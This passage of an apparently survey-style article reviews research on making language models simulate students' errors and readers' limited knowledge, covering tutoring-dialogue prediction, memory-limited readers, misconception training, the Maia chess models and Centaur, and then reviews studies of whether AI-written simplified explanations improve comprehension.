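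Borchers and colleagues repeated the experiment with WizardLM-2 7B, a small open model, which also overestimated the students. No teacher made the same predictions, so it's unclear how much better a person would do, especially since a remark like "Two atoms" gives little indication of whether the student's next step will succeed. With only 10 students, the results may also reflect how a few of them happened to talk.

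*INSIDE the Student's Mind* (Niousha, Kang and Norouzi, 2026) used a model to reconstruct students' thoughts, because recordings of students thinking aloud are rare. The researchers used programs that students had submitted in an introductory Berkeley course where an AI tutor could comment on each failed attempt. They gave GPT-5 an attempt, the tutor's comments and the student's next attempt, and had it write the thoughts that might have led from one attempt to the next. They then trained small models to produce both the thoughts and the next attempt.

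On two representative problems, the students' first attempts passed few of the automatic tests, and their pass rate rose sharply near the end. This rise is partly expected, because students could resubmit until their programs passed every test. Models given only instructions to imitate a student passed about 80% of the tests from the start, and their pass rate hardly changed.

Training brought the models' pass rates much closer to the students'. Niousha and colleagues measured the distance between the two distributions of pass rates, where 0 means they are identical. On problems that appeared in the training data, the distance was 0.60 for GPT-5, about 0.15 for small models trained on programs alone, and 0.05 for those also trained on the reconstructed thoughts. On new problems, training on the thoughts gave no such advantage.

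The reconstructed thoughts may not be what the students were thinking. GPT-5 wrote them with access to what each student did next, so they were bound to fit those actions. When the trained models had to produce thoughts without this information, at most 58% of the changes they described matched changes the student made. The best model without the training reached 56%.

### Predicting a pupil's next message

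Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, compared simulated students with real ones message by message. They used about 1,900 online chats in which human tutors helped middle-school pupils with mathematics questions on Eedi. A model read the real conversation up to one of the tutor's messages and wrote the pupil's reply, which the researchers compared with the real reply in seven ways:

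- whether it did the same kind of thing, such as giving an answer, acknowledging the tutor or going off topic;
- whether it was correct when the pupil's was correct and wrong when the pupil's was wrong;
- whether it contained the same error, if the pupil made one;
- whether it suggested a similar change in what the pupil knew;
- how similar it was in meaning, using embeddings;
- how many of the same words it used in the same order;
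- how well it fitted what the tutor said next.

Language models did most of the scoring. Three people who had taught or tutored mathematics checked a sample of 190 messages, and their judgements agreed fairly well with the automatic scores.

The table shows four of the seven measures.

| | Same kind of message | Both right or both wrong | Same error | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
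| GPT-4.1 with basic instructions | 50% | 59% | 2% | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 mini with reasoning | 58% | 59% | 1% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1 with a summary of the pupil's behaviour | 51% | 68% | 19% | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after fine-tuning on real chats | 67% | 57% | 7% | 0.74 |
| The same model after further training on the scores | 68% | 58% | 5% | 0.74 |

Fine-tuning a small model on real chats generally worked better than giving instructions to a much larger one, except in the second column, where the larger models did slightly better. Both the larger models and the pupils mostly wrote correct answers, so a model could do fairly well in that column without predicting any mistakes.

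Some of the improvement from fine-tuning was in style. Pupils wrote about 4 words per message, while GPT-4.1 wrote about 11 even after seeing a sample chat. When a tutor invited one pupil to enter an answer, the pupil wrote "yes" and the fine-tuned model wrote "yes thank you". GPT-5 mini wrote "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D." After the further training, the fine-tuned models were slightly too brief, at about 2 words per message. They also wrote in much the same way for every pupil.

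None of the models reproduced errors well. Even with the summary in the third row, which described how the pupil behaved in the same conversation the model had to predict, the model matched only 19% of the errors. Scarlatos and colleagues note that the best achievable score is unknown because pupils' behaviour is partly random.

Information about the pupil's past helps a little. *Who Am I?* (Duan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used earlier answers and chats from 670 pupils on a mathematics platform. GPT-5.4 matched 8 to 11% of the pupils' errors, depending on how the researchers presented this history. Llama 3.1 8B matched 10% when fine-tuned without the history and 11% when fine-tuned with it. It reached 15% when a second model, trained for the purpose, first summarised what each pupil knew and how they usually wrote.

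People who talk to simulated students can still find them convincing. In *GeoDial* (2026), annotators held tutoring conversations about geometry with simulated students and rated the students' realism 4.5 out of 5 on average. These ratings are compatible with the low scores for matching errors, because a reply can be typical of students without being what a particular student would say. The annotators also had no real student's replies for comparison.

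### Predicting the pupil instead of playing one

A model may be better at describing what a pupil will do than at playing the pupil. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HACHIMI-II* on two sets of tutoring chats, one from Eedi and one from Khan Academy. When the model Qwen3.5-397B played the pupil, it made no error in 82 to 93% of the messages where the real pupil had made one.

Jiang and colleagues then had the same model write about the pupil in the third person. It predicted what the pupil understood, whether the pupil would make an error, and at which step. A program turned these predictions into limits on the reply, and the model wrote a reply within them. This method uses the model's knowledge instead of requiring the model to hide it. One pupil, for instance, expanded 3(n − 4) as 3n − 4. Knowing that the correct answer is 3n − 12 makes it easier to see that a pupil might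 forget to multiply the 4. On this problem, all four role-playing methods gave the correct answer, and the new method gave 3n − 4, as the pupil had.

The new method reproduced 32% of the errors in the Eedi chats and 57% in the Khan Academy chats, compared with 17% and 11% for the best role-playing method. These figures are not comparable with those of Scarlatos and colleagues, because an error counted as reproduced if it matched the original in the kind of knowledge involved, the stage of the solution and the type of cause, even if the wrong answers differed.

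Describing the pupil in the third person was not enough to produce the improvement. When Jiang and colleagues kept the description but removed the step that predicts what the pupil understands and will get wrong, the share of errors reproduced in the Eedi chats fell from 32% to 10%.

The method also made many errors that the pupils did not. Its scores on the Khan Academy chats imply that only about a quarter of its errors matched a real one. The rest either differed from the pupil's error or came where the pupil had made none, so a tutor who relied on these predictions would often prepare for the wrong mistake.

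## Limiting or training a model so that it errs as people do

Telling a model to act like a student doesn't remove anything it knows. Researchers have therefore tried restricting what a model can use, or training it on people's errors and choices.

### Why better models can fit people worse

The problem also appears in ordinary reading, where the model has no role to play. People read a word faster when they can see it coming. Researchers time readers by tracking their eyes or by having them press a key to reveal each word, then check whether a language model's probability for each word predicts the time. They often convert the probability to surprisal, which is high for unexpected words:

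surprisal = −log₂ P(word | the words before it)

*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) uses the example of a sentence that begins "Elvis Presley was born in the city of". Suppose a model gives "Tupelo" a probability of 0.9, which is a surprisal of 0.15 bits. A reader who doesn't know where Elvis was born might give it 0.01, or 6.6 bits. She will probably slow down at "Tupelo", although the model's low surprisal implies that she won't.

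In early studies, models that predicted text more accurately also predicted reading times better. From about 2022 the relationship reversed, as models became much better than people at guessing the next word. Oh and Linzen attribute the reversal to two advantages models have over people. One is long-term memory. Llama 3 learned from as many as 15 trillion words, while an English-speaking child has met at most 100 million by age 12, and models forget less of what they read. The other is short-term memory, because a model can look back at every earlier word in a text. Readers struggle to work out who ate the malt in "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", but the models' probabilities don't predict how much people slow down at "ate".

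Several findings support this account. Large models predict proper names especially well, and these are hard to predict without knowing the facts. Oh and Schuler (2023) found the best fit to reading times in models trained on only about two billion tokens (words or parts of words). Restricting a model's access to earlier words improved the fit in several studies but worsened it in one from 2025. Oh and Linzen call the evidence preliminary because most of it comes from people reading ordinary texts, with no measure of what each reader already knew.

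Giving a model less knowledge doesn't always improve its predictions, either. In a 2026 study they cite, some training on biology and physics textbooks helped a model predict the reading times of people with expertise in those subjects, but too much made its predictions worse. The model's knowledge needs to roughly match that of the particular reader.

### Telling a model which grade it is in

The simplest way to ask a model to answer as if it knew less is to name a school grade. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) tests this with 11 models and 489 multiple-choice questions from a national test of American pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12. The researchers used the Rasch model to turn each model's score into a percentile, where 50 is the average pupil in that grade. The table gives the fourth-grade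 results for six of the models.

| | Maths, no role | Maths, as an average fourth-grader | Reading, no role | Reading, as an average fourth-grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 98.9 | 98.3 | 99.3 | 99.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.6 | 97.6 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 99.8 | 75.3 | 99.9 | 24.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89.0 | 44.7 | 99.7 | 61.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.7 | 58.9 | 94.3 | 67.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.6 | 18.5 | 98.2 | 5.2 |

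The role made almost no difference to o3-mini or Llama 3.1 70B, but in reading it took Qwen2.5 7B from the top of the class to barely above the 4.1 that random guessing would earn. No combination of model and instruction worked for every grade and subject, and LearnLM, which Google had tuned for teaching, was no more reliable than the general models. These models are now old, but the next experiment shows the same problem in newer ones.

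The most detailed instruction was to consider whether an average pupil would get the question right and, if not, to give the pupil's most likely wrong answer. It changed the scores more than the shorter instructions did, though not always for the better. The instruction would distort the results even if the model estimated difficulty perfectly. If an average pupil has a 60% chance on each of 100 questions, she will get about 60 right. A model that estimates this correctly and follows the instruction will give the right answer every time and score 100. To match her score, it would have to answer 40% of the questions wrongly.

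Even a model at exactly the 50th percentile could get quite different questions wrong from the ones pupils find hard, because the percentile shows only roughly how many it got wrong.

### Limiting what the model can remember

Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, restricted the information a model could use instead of asking it to hold back. Their data covered 750 questions about 156 texts, answered by 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6. They compared their simulations with half of the pupils, who got 69% of the questions right. When told to answer as a typical pupil of 10 or 11 who might make mistakes, GPT-5.4 got 97% right and Gemini 3.7 Flash over 98%.

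The simulator first has the model write down a few facts from the text. It then takes the text away, and the model has to answer from those facts alone. In one version, the model writes down up to four facts before seeing any question, like a pupil who reads the text once. In the other, it sees the question first and writes down at most two facts that seem relevant, like a pupil who scans for the answer. The limits come from research suggesting that adults can hold about four items in mind at once.

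Suppose a question asks why a girl's parents were worried, and the answer depends on three facts: she missed the bus, the next one came an hour later, and her phone was dead. A model that can hold only two facts has to answer without one of them.

The second column of the table shows the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the distributions of individual scores for simulated and real pupils, where 0 means no difference. The last column shows the correlation between how hard each question was for the simulated pupils and for the real ones.

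| | Gap in average score, in percentage points | Difference in spread | Correlation for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other half of the real pupils | 2.6 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Random guessing | 30.9 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, told to act as a pupil | 29.8 | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, four facts | 9.1 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, told to act as a pupil | 28.5 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
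| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, four facts | 3.1 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, two facts for each question | 23.8 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

Reading once with a limit of four facts brought the scores of all six models in the study much closer to the pupils'. It did much less to predict which questions pupils would find hard. Random guessing correlated better with real difficulty than any of the six models did with four facts. Guessing does well here because true-or-false questions are easy to guess and questions with several boxes to tick are hard to guess, and pupils also did worst on the ones with boxes. Still, a simulator that captured pupils' difficulties should do better than guessing. The scanning version beat guessing on this measure with four of the six models, but its average scores stayed far too high.

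The results were also about as good overall when Balog and Bakken had the model keep random facts instead of the most important ones. They accept that their simulator doesn't read like a child, because a capable model chooses the facts and writes them down accurately, while a ten-year-old may remember an irrelevant detail or get a fact wrong. They claim only that restricting the amount of information makes the results more like those of real pupils.

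### Specifying what a simulated learner knows

A memory limit describes only one thing about a pupil. Yuan and colleagues, who argued that a model can't "unknow" what it has learned, want every simulated student to come with a fuller description. Yuan and colleagues call it an epistemic state specification. It lists what the student knows and can use at a given moment, where the student's errors come from, and how all of this changes with teaching. They define five levels:

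- E0: the developer specifies nothing about the student's knowledge.
- E1: the student has fixed knowledge or a fixed set of errors.
- E2: the student's knowledge changes with an outside signal, such as the current chapter of a course.
- E3: stable misconceptions or incomplete procedures cause the student's errors.
- E4: the developer has fitted the student's knowledge, and the way it changes, to records of real learners.

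By these definitions, an instruction to act like a fifth-grader would be E0 and the four-fact reader would be E1. The labels clarify what a developer is claiming, but they can't ensure that the model behaves as claimed. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the third-grader's profile included a detailed misconception, and the models still departed from it.

A model can also build the description from a learner's earlier work. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Embracing Imperfection*, did this for 100 students learning Python. For each student, a model went through 40 past exercises, listed the concepts they involved and recorded whether the student had made a mistake with each concept. Given a new exercise, it looked up the relevant concepts, predicted what the student would do, and revised a program until it matched the prediction. They report that this doubled accuracy and realism compared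 with other methods, without training the model. But the method relied on ten trained annotators' descriptions of what each student did in every exercise, and few schools have such records.

### Training on errors

Training can give a model a misconception. In *LLM-based Cognitive Models of Students with Misconceptions*, Sonkar, Chen and colleagues (2024) say that such a model should apply the misconception on at least 90% of the problems where it is relevant and solve at least 90% of other problems correctly.

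Researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to solve 15 types of linear equation, then trained it on computer-generated solutions that contained a misconception. One misconception is to add the number outside a bracket instead of multiplying by it, so 3(x + 2) becomes 3 + (x + 2). After 100 examples, the model made this error less than 1% of the time. After 800, it did so 90% of the time, but it solved only 23% of problems correctly, down from at least 90% before, and it had started making errors on problems where the misconception was irrelevant.

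Adding one correct solution for every four faulty ones largely solved this. The model kept the misconception, and its accuracy rose to 87%. (Sonkar and colleagues call this overall accuracy, but the misconception applies to four of the 15 types of equation. A model that followed it 90% of the time on those could get at most about 76% of all problems right, so the figure probably covers only the other types.)

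Some misconceptions were much easier to teach than others. The model needed 100 examples to learn to solve Ax = B as x = B, but even after 3,200 examples, it treated A(B × C) as A × B × A × C only 9% of the time.

Liu and colleagues later studied how models acquire misconceptions and found the same tendency to over-apply an error in Llama 3.1 8B and two other small models. They also trained each model on ten misconceptions at once, as an AI tutor would need. This time accuracy rose, from 93% to 98%.

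Liu and colleagues suggest that seeing many kinds of error helps a model distinguish correct reasoning from faulty reasoning. A simpler explanation may be that the model learns to make errors only when asked. Four of the ten misconceptions apply to every equation in the set, and for 2x = 6 they give 8, 6, −4 and ⅓. A model can reproduce all four only if the question includes a cue for which one to use. A model trained on a single misconception may have had no such cue.

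Getting enough data is a practical problem. With 80 examples of each misconception, the models reliably learned only one of the ten, and a class of 30 pupils won't produce 80 examples of a rare misconception. School records also tend to contain only final answers, and the models couldn't learn a misconception without the intermediate steps.

Computer-generated solutions avoid these shortages, but each faulty one follows its rule exactly. The pupils VanLehn studied were less consistent, so a model that meets the 90% standard may apply a misconception more consistently than a pupil who has it.

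### Learning from players' moves

Chess offers far more records of human error than any school. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) used games from Lichess, a free website where people had played over a billion games. Lichess gives every player a skill rating, which averages about 1500. The researchers tried to predict the move that a player with a given rating made in a given position.

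Chess programs already came in weakened versions that ordinary players could beat, usually made by limiting how many moves ahead the program looks. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested whether this also makes a program's moves more human. Limiting Stockfish, the reigning computer champion, in this way makes it lose more often without making it play like a weak human. Its versions matched between 33% and 41% of human moves, and all of them matched strong players better than weak ones. Even for fairly weak players, the strongest versions predicted moves best.

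Leela, a program that learned by playing against itself, did somewhat better, but no version of it was suited to players of a particular level. Maia has a similar design but learns from human games. Its nine models, one for each rating level from 1100 to 1900, were each trained on 12 million games. Maia uses the position and the last few moves to pick the move a player is most likely to make.

| | Best match with human moves | Players' rating at that point |
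|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, strongest version tested | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia trained on players rated 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia trained on players rated 1500 | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia trained on players rated 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |

Maia also almost always predicted serious mistakes better than Leela did, although every program predicted good moves more accurately than bad ones. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also trained a separate network to predict whether a player's next move would be a blunder, meaning one that cuts the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. This network clearly outperformed the other methods they tried.

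A model trained to predict players' moves can play better than those players. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), the Maia model trained on players rated 1100 had a rating of 1487 in fast games. The likely reason is that it always plays the most probable move. If 60% of players at that level answer a threat and 40% overlook it, Maia will answer it every time. The detailed instruction to imitate a fourth-grader has the same flaw, and in both cases the remedy would be to choose moves or answers in proportion to their probabilities.

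Later chess models extended this approach. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate models with a single one for all skill levels, trained on 169 million games. The model in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) also predicts how long players think and when they resign. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) points out that Maia does not explicitly represent how players reach their decisions. It reports that a method that represents players' behaviour more directly improved prediction by 25%.

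### Expecting people to choose too well

Language models are trained on a lot of text about people's decisions, so they might predict those decisions without special training. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 9,831 choices between gambles. For example, someone might choose between $5 for certain and a 60% chance of $10. The gamble has the higher expected value (0.6 × $10 = $6), but many people would take the $5.

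The table shows the results when the models reasoned step by step before predicting what a person would choose.

| | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with the highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People | – | 0.48 |

The more capable models predicted that people would follow expected value almost perfectly, and reasoning made this error worse. When GPT-4 Turbo answered immediately, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.41 with expected value, yet it predicted people's choices nearly as well (0.60).

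But the models' predictions did partly reflect how people depart from the rule. A model that followed expected value, apart from some random errors, would correlate with people's choices at 0.48 at most. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation was 0.64, so it must often have departed from the rule where people also do, though it predicted far too few of these departures.

People also interpret one another's choices as more rational than they are. In another experiment, the models inferred what somebody liked from what that person had chosen, and GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with those of human participants. A simulation that is too rational may therefore seem realistic to a person judging it, so researchers have to compare it with what people do.

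Newer research suggests that the bias depends on the kind of decision. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several families of models experiments designed to reveal human biases. On questions about preferences, larger and more advanced models answered more like people, but on questions about beliefs, they often gave the rational answer. These were the models' own answers, and a model that answers rationally could in principle still predict correctly that people won't.

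### Centaur and its critics

Training on people's choices can reduce the problem. Binz and Schulz (2023) had already fine-tuned a language model on the same set of gambles, and it predicted people's choices about as well as machine-learning models built for the purpose. Binz and colleagues (2025) extended this approach in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They described 160 psychological experiments in words and fine-tuned a language model on over 10 million choices by more than 60,000 participants. They presented the resulting model, Centaur, as a step towards a unified theory of the mind.

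Critics mostly object to the theoretical claims made for Centaur. *Centaur: A model without a theory* accepts that the model predicted people's responses better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments, and that the collection of data is valuable. It disputes the claim that this work contributes to a unified theory of cognition. In July 2025, *Science* reported other scientists' doubts about whether Centaur's results would generalise. They pointed out that Centaur could recall far more digits than a person can and respond with superhuman reaction times.

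As the digits illustrate, a model fine-tuned on people's choices can learn which option they usually pick and still have the near-perfect short-term memory that Oh and Linzen describe. That may not matter in an experiment about gambles, where all the information is on the screen, but it would matter a lot in predicting whether somebody will remember a warning from the beginning of a long document.

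### Causes or frequencies

The methods need very different amounts of human data, and they reproduce different things.

| | Human data needed | Tested on | What it reproduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a school grade | None | School maths and reading | At best, the average score |
| Four-fact memory | None beyond research on memory | Norwegian reading tests | Roughly the spread of scores, but not which questions are hard |
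| Training on a misconception | A catalogue of errors, from which a program writes hundreds of solutions or more | Linear equations | The rule behind an error, but not how common it is |
| Maia | 12 million games for each rating level | Chess, mostly at ratings close to the training data | How often players make each move |
| Centaur | Over 10 million choices | 160 psychological experiments | How often people make each choice |

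In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) argues that predicting a decision is not evidence of having found its cause, because several causes can lead to the same decision. A plausible explanation from the model doesn't establish the cause either, since the model could have generated it only after predicting the choice. Wang proposes that researchers specify a cause and then look for evidence that would distinguish it from the alternatives. Brown and Burton did this for subtraction by looking for problems on which two faulty rules give different answers.

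The chess model Maia has learned what players do in millions of positions, but it does not work through a position as they would. Players look ahead, yet Maia predicted their moves 5 to 10 percentage points less accurately when researchers let it look ahead too. Its training is enough to predict games like those it was trained on. If players had an hour for each move instead of a few seconds, they would presumably overlook less, and Maia would probably need new games to learn what they overlook.

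The memory-limited reader is based on a testable explanation, that pupils fail because they can't hold enough facts in mind. If so, questions that require them to connect several parts of a text should be much harder than questions about a single fact. In the Norwegian data, pupils did only slightly worse on questions that required connections. The categories are broad, and a question about a single fact can be hard for other reasons, such as an unfamiliar word. But the result suggests that memory explains only part of these pupils' errors, which would fit the simulator's poor predictions of which questions are hard.

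Training a model on misconceptions comes closest to reproducing the cause of pupils' errors, because a model that has learned a faulty rule can apply it to equations it has never seen. The model still has no information about how many pupils follow the rule. A teacher could get that number from a class's test results, if the questions distinguish one misconception from another, and combine it with the model's answers to predict which mistakes the class will make on a new test.

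## Writing explanations that less expert readers understand

It is hard to know whether an explanation has helped its readers, because researchers measure four different things:

- readability, which is how simple the text looks to a formula that counts such things as sentence length;
- felt understanding, which is how clear readers say the text was, or how confident they are that they understood it;
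- tested comprehension, which is how many questions about the text they answer correctly;
- ability to use it, which is how well they do afterwards on a task the explanation was meant to teach.

One common readability formula, the Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level, estimates the American school grade a text is suitable for:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The formula is meant for longer passages, but a short example shows that it doesn't measure whether an explanation includes what the reader needs to know. "Remember to borrow" has three words and six syllables, so it scores at grade 9.2. "You must borrow" has three words and four syllables, so it scores at grade 1.3. A pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger can't learn from either sentence when she should borrow.

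### Simpler versions of difficult texts

The largest experiment on tested comprehension is in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, by Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues at Google (2025). The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite 31 short texts in simpler language while keeping all the information. They gave the original text, the simplified one or both to 4,563 people without a background in the subject. Each text came with two multiple-choice questions, which the researchers had written without seeing the simplified versions.

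People who read the simplified texts got 48.2% of the questions right, compared with 44.3% for people who read the originals. Both groups did worse when they had to answer without looking back at the text, but the difference stayed at about 4 percentage points.

The benefit was 14.6 points for medical research articles, and between 3.5 and 5.5 for finance, law, and aerospace and computing. Since the overall benefit was 3.9 points, the other two subjects, biology and literature, must have averaged a loss of about 2 points, which could easily be chance. Yet people who read the simplified biology and literature texts were significantly more confident in their answers. In those subjects, simplification seems to have made people feel they understood more without improving their comprehension, which could also make them readier to accept wrong answers.

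The question with the largest gain, 38 points, was about a disease that combines emphysema with scarring of the lungs. Gemini rewrote "unexpectedly preserved lung volumes" to say that lung volume stays about the same, which is unusual. It also added short definitions of emphysema and fibrosis. Readers who don't know these words can't follow the passage without the definitions, though a specialist would find them unnecessary.

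A simplified text can be better than the original but still worse than what a person would have written. *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) used 50 biomedical abstracts that already had plain-language summaries written by people. GPT-4 wrote six more summaries of each abstract, following different instructions, such as to keep the language simple or to stay close to the facts. The researchers tested the summaries on 150 people without medical training.

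GPT-4's summaries scored as easier to read than the human-written ones on three readability formulas, and people rated both about equally clear. But people answered significantly more comprehension questions correctly after reading the human-written summaries. The summaries written under an instruction to keep the language simple got the lowest simplicity ratings of all.

People who rated a summary highly also tended to answer slightly more questions correctly. Ratings of the summary's accuracy and background information were the best predictors. Background may also help explain why the human summaries worked better. GPT-4 saw only the abstract, while the people who wrote the human summaries presumably knew more about the study and could explain why it mattered. If so, part of GPT-4's disadvantage came from missing information rather than from failing to anticipate what readers would misunderstand.

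Only about a third of the responses passed the researchers' strictest checks for attention and working time, and the main comparison also included the rest. But careless answers would normally hide a difference between summaries rather than create one. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so newer models may do better.

### Writing for a particular level

An explanation that works for one reader may be useless to another. In *ELI-WHY* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 answered questions such as why leaves change colour in the fall. It wrote a separate explanation for people with an elementary-school, high-school or graduate education. Raters who didn't know the intended level then guessed it.

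Raters correctly guessed the intended level of only about half of GPT-4's explanations, when random guessing would be right a third of the time. They thought most of the explanations were written for high-school readers. For 40 of the questions, the researchers also collected explanations from the web for each level, and raters identified the intended level of 79% of these.

GPT-4 changed its writing for different readers, but not enough. On a scale where lower scores mean harder text, its explanations averaged 54 for elementary school, 46 for high school and 35 for graduates. A score of 54 usually indicates high-school-level text.

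Joshi and colleagues also asked people at each level of education whether an explanation introduced a concept that was new to them and connected it to something they knew. GPT-4's explanations met both conditions about 20% less often than the web explanations. GPT-4 did worst with physics graduates, for whom its graduate-level explanations met both conditions on only 19% of the questions.

The web explanations had an advantage because the researchers could search sources already written for each audience, using journals for graduate-level explanations and a forum called Explain Like I'm Five for the simplest ones. The study didn't test readers on what they had read, so it measured only how readable the explanations were and whether readers felt they understood them. A physics graduate might learn something from an explanation that seems too easy, and an elementary-school reader might feel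 that an explanation connects with what she knows but still misunderstand it.

### Learning to do something new

Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, used a stricter test, in which people had to apply what an explanation had taught them. The task was to find a faulty component in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best strategy is to choose a test that splits the remaining suspects in half. If a test separates a share p of equally likely suspects from the rest, the information it gives is

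H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With eight suspects, a test that splits them four and four gives 1 bit of information, while a test that splits them one and seven gives only 0.54 bits.

A program learned this strategy and expressed it as code, which several language models then turned into plain-English explanations. Three models acting as judges (DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini) preferred these explanations to hand-written templates from earlier studies, although those templates had taught people to play a game and sort a list.

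In the human trial, 62 people got the AI explanations, 42 got short explanations by experts, and 40 got none. All practised on circuits with feedback. They then chose the first test for new circuits and for two problems with the same structure: finding a blockage in water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks.

The experts' explanations didn't produce a significant benefit overall either. They seemed to help participants who had done well on their first problem, but comparing subgroups can easily turn up differences by chance. With groups of this size, the trial could have missed a modest benefit from the AI explanations.

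Still, the judges' high ratings were a poor reason to expect people to learn. The judges' criteria included depth, creativity and level of detail, which favour long explanations, whereas the experts had simply stated the rule for choosing a test. Ai and colleagues suggest that an explanation can do more harm than good if understanding it takes more effort than solving the problem alone.

### Putting tutors' knowledge into words

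Experts often struggle to explain how they do a task, perhaps for the same reason that they overlook steps beginners find difficult (the expert blind spot). *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could work out how experts do a task by watching them.

The researchers gave GPT-4o 320 real exchanges in which a primary-school pupil made a mistake in mathematics, each with a reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. GPT-4o then wrote a list of steps describing how the experts decided what to say. For comparison, the researchers used a three-step guide that an earlier study had based on interviews with four expert tutors. They also had GPT-4o write one list without seeing any exchanges and another based on the exchanges but limited to three steps.

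The researchers then divided 456 people who had never tutored mathematics into five groups. Everyone saw the same three exchanges with expert replies. Four groups also got a guide and notes on how the expert replies followed it. Each person then replied to five new mistakes, and GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table shows how far the novices' average scores fell below those of experts who replied to the same mistakes.

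| Guide the novices received | Gap to the experts, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without any exchanges | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the exchanges, limited to three | 0.46 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the exchanges, with no limit | −0.09 |

The guide based on interviews closed about half of the gap, and GPT-4o's unrestricted guide closed all of it. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.7, so the study doesn't prove that these novices were as good as experts. The 0.52 difference between the last two guides is more certain, because it was statistically significant.

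Most of this difference came from caring, on which novices with GPT-4o's guide scored 0.82 points higher than those with the interview-based guide. Their advantage for usefulness, inferred from the figures, was only about 0.2 and could be chance. Two of the eight steps in GPT-4o's guide were to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort and to end with encouragement. About 60% of the replies from novices with this guide opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". The interview-based guide mentioned encouragement only as one of ten possible strategies. GPT-4o had identified something the experts did that their own guide didn't emphasise, though praise doesn't show a pupil what went wrong.

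Nobody gave the replies to pupils, so the study can't show whether pupils would have learned more from them. Eight experienced tutors scored a sample of replies, and their rankings agreed with GPT-4o's more closely for caring (a correlation of 0.79) than for usefulness (0.54). Grok 4 Fast's scores showed a similar pattern to GPT-4o's, so the result doesn't seem to depend on GPT-4o giving its own advice higher scores.

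Some evidence suggests that GPT-4o learned more from the exchanges than how to be kind. Its own replies were 0.4 to 0.6 points more useful when it used this guide than when it used general tips for correcting students in any subject. This seems to require a fairly capable model, though. When Cho and colleagues repeated this part of the study with Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, its guides did not improve its own replies.

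### Testing articles on simulated readers

Testing every draft of an explanation on people would be slow and expensive, so *KNOWLEDGEGAIN* (Soós, Jiang and Wu, 2026) builds simulated readers for science news.

Their method starts with the abstract of a scientific paper. A model writes six questions about it: two true-or-false questions, two multiple-choice questions about stated facts, and two that require some inference. Every question also has the option "I do not know". A reader answers the questions, reads an article about the paper, and answers the same questions again without looking back. The researchers then calculate two scores:

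gain = share correct after − share correct before

normalised gain = (share correct after − share correct before) / (1 − share correct before)

A reader whose score rises from 20% to 80% has a gain of 0.6 and a normalised gain of 0.75, because she learned three-quarters of what she didn't know. One whose score rises from 50% to 80% has a gain of 0.3 and a normalised gain of 0.6.

In a first test, 30 science and engineering students answered questions about 30 papers before and after reading news articles, abstracts or social media posts about them. They got roughly 21% of the questions right before reading. They got 80% right after reading a news article, 75% after an abstract and 49% after a post.

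The researchers then built the simulator around these students' answers. The model plays one of five types of reader, such as one who gives up easily or one who confidently misremembers details, in the proportions found among the students. After reading, it writes down what that reader would remember and answers from these notes alone, much like the memory-limited readers of Balog and Bakken. It gives each option a probability, and the program picks an answer at random according to those probabilities.

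The table shows how the answers changed as the researchers added each part.

| | Correct | Wrong | "I do not know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real students | 35.2% | 40.7% | 24.1% |
| Model answering directly | 91.6% | 8.4% | 0% |
| With types of reader | 90.2% | 9.8% | 0% |
| And limited memory | 77.6% | 22.4% | 0% |
| And the option "I do not know" | 52.9% | 8.5% | 38.6% |
| And random choice by probability | 38.2% | 31.0% | 30.8% |

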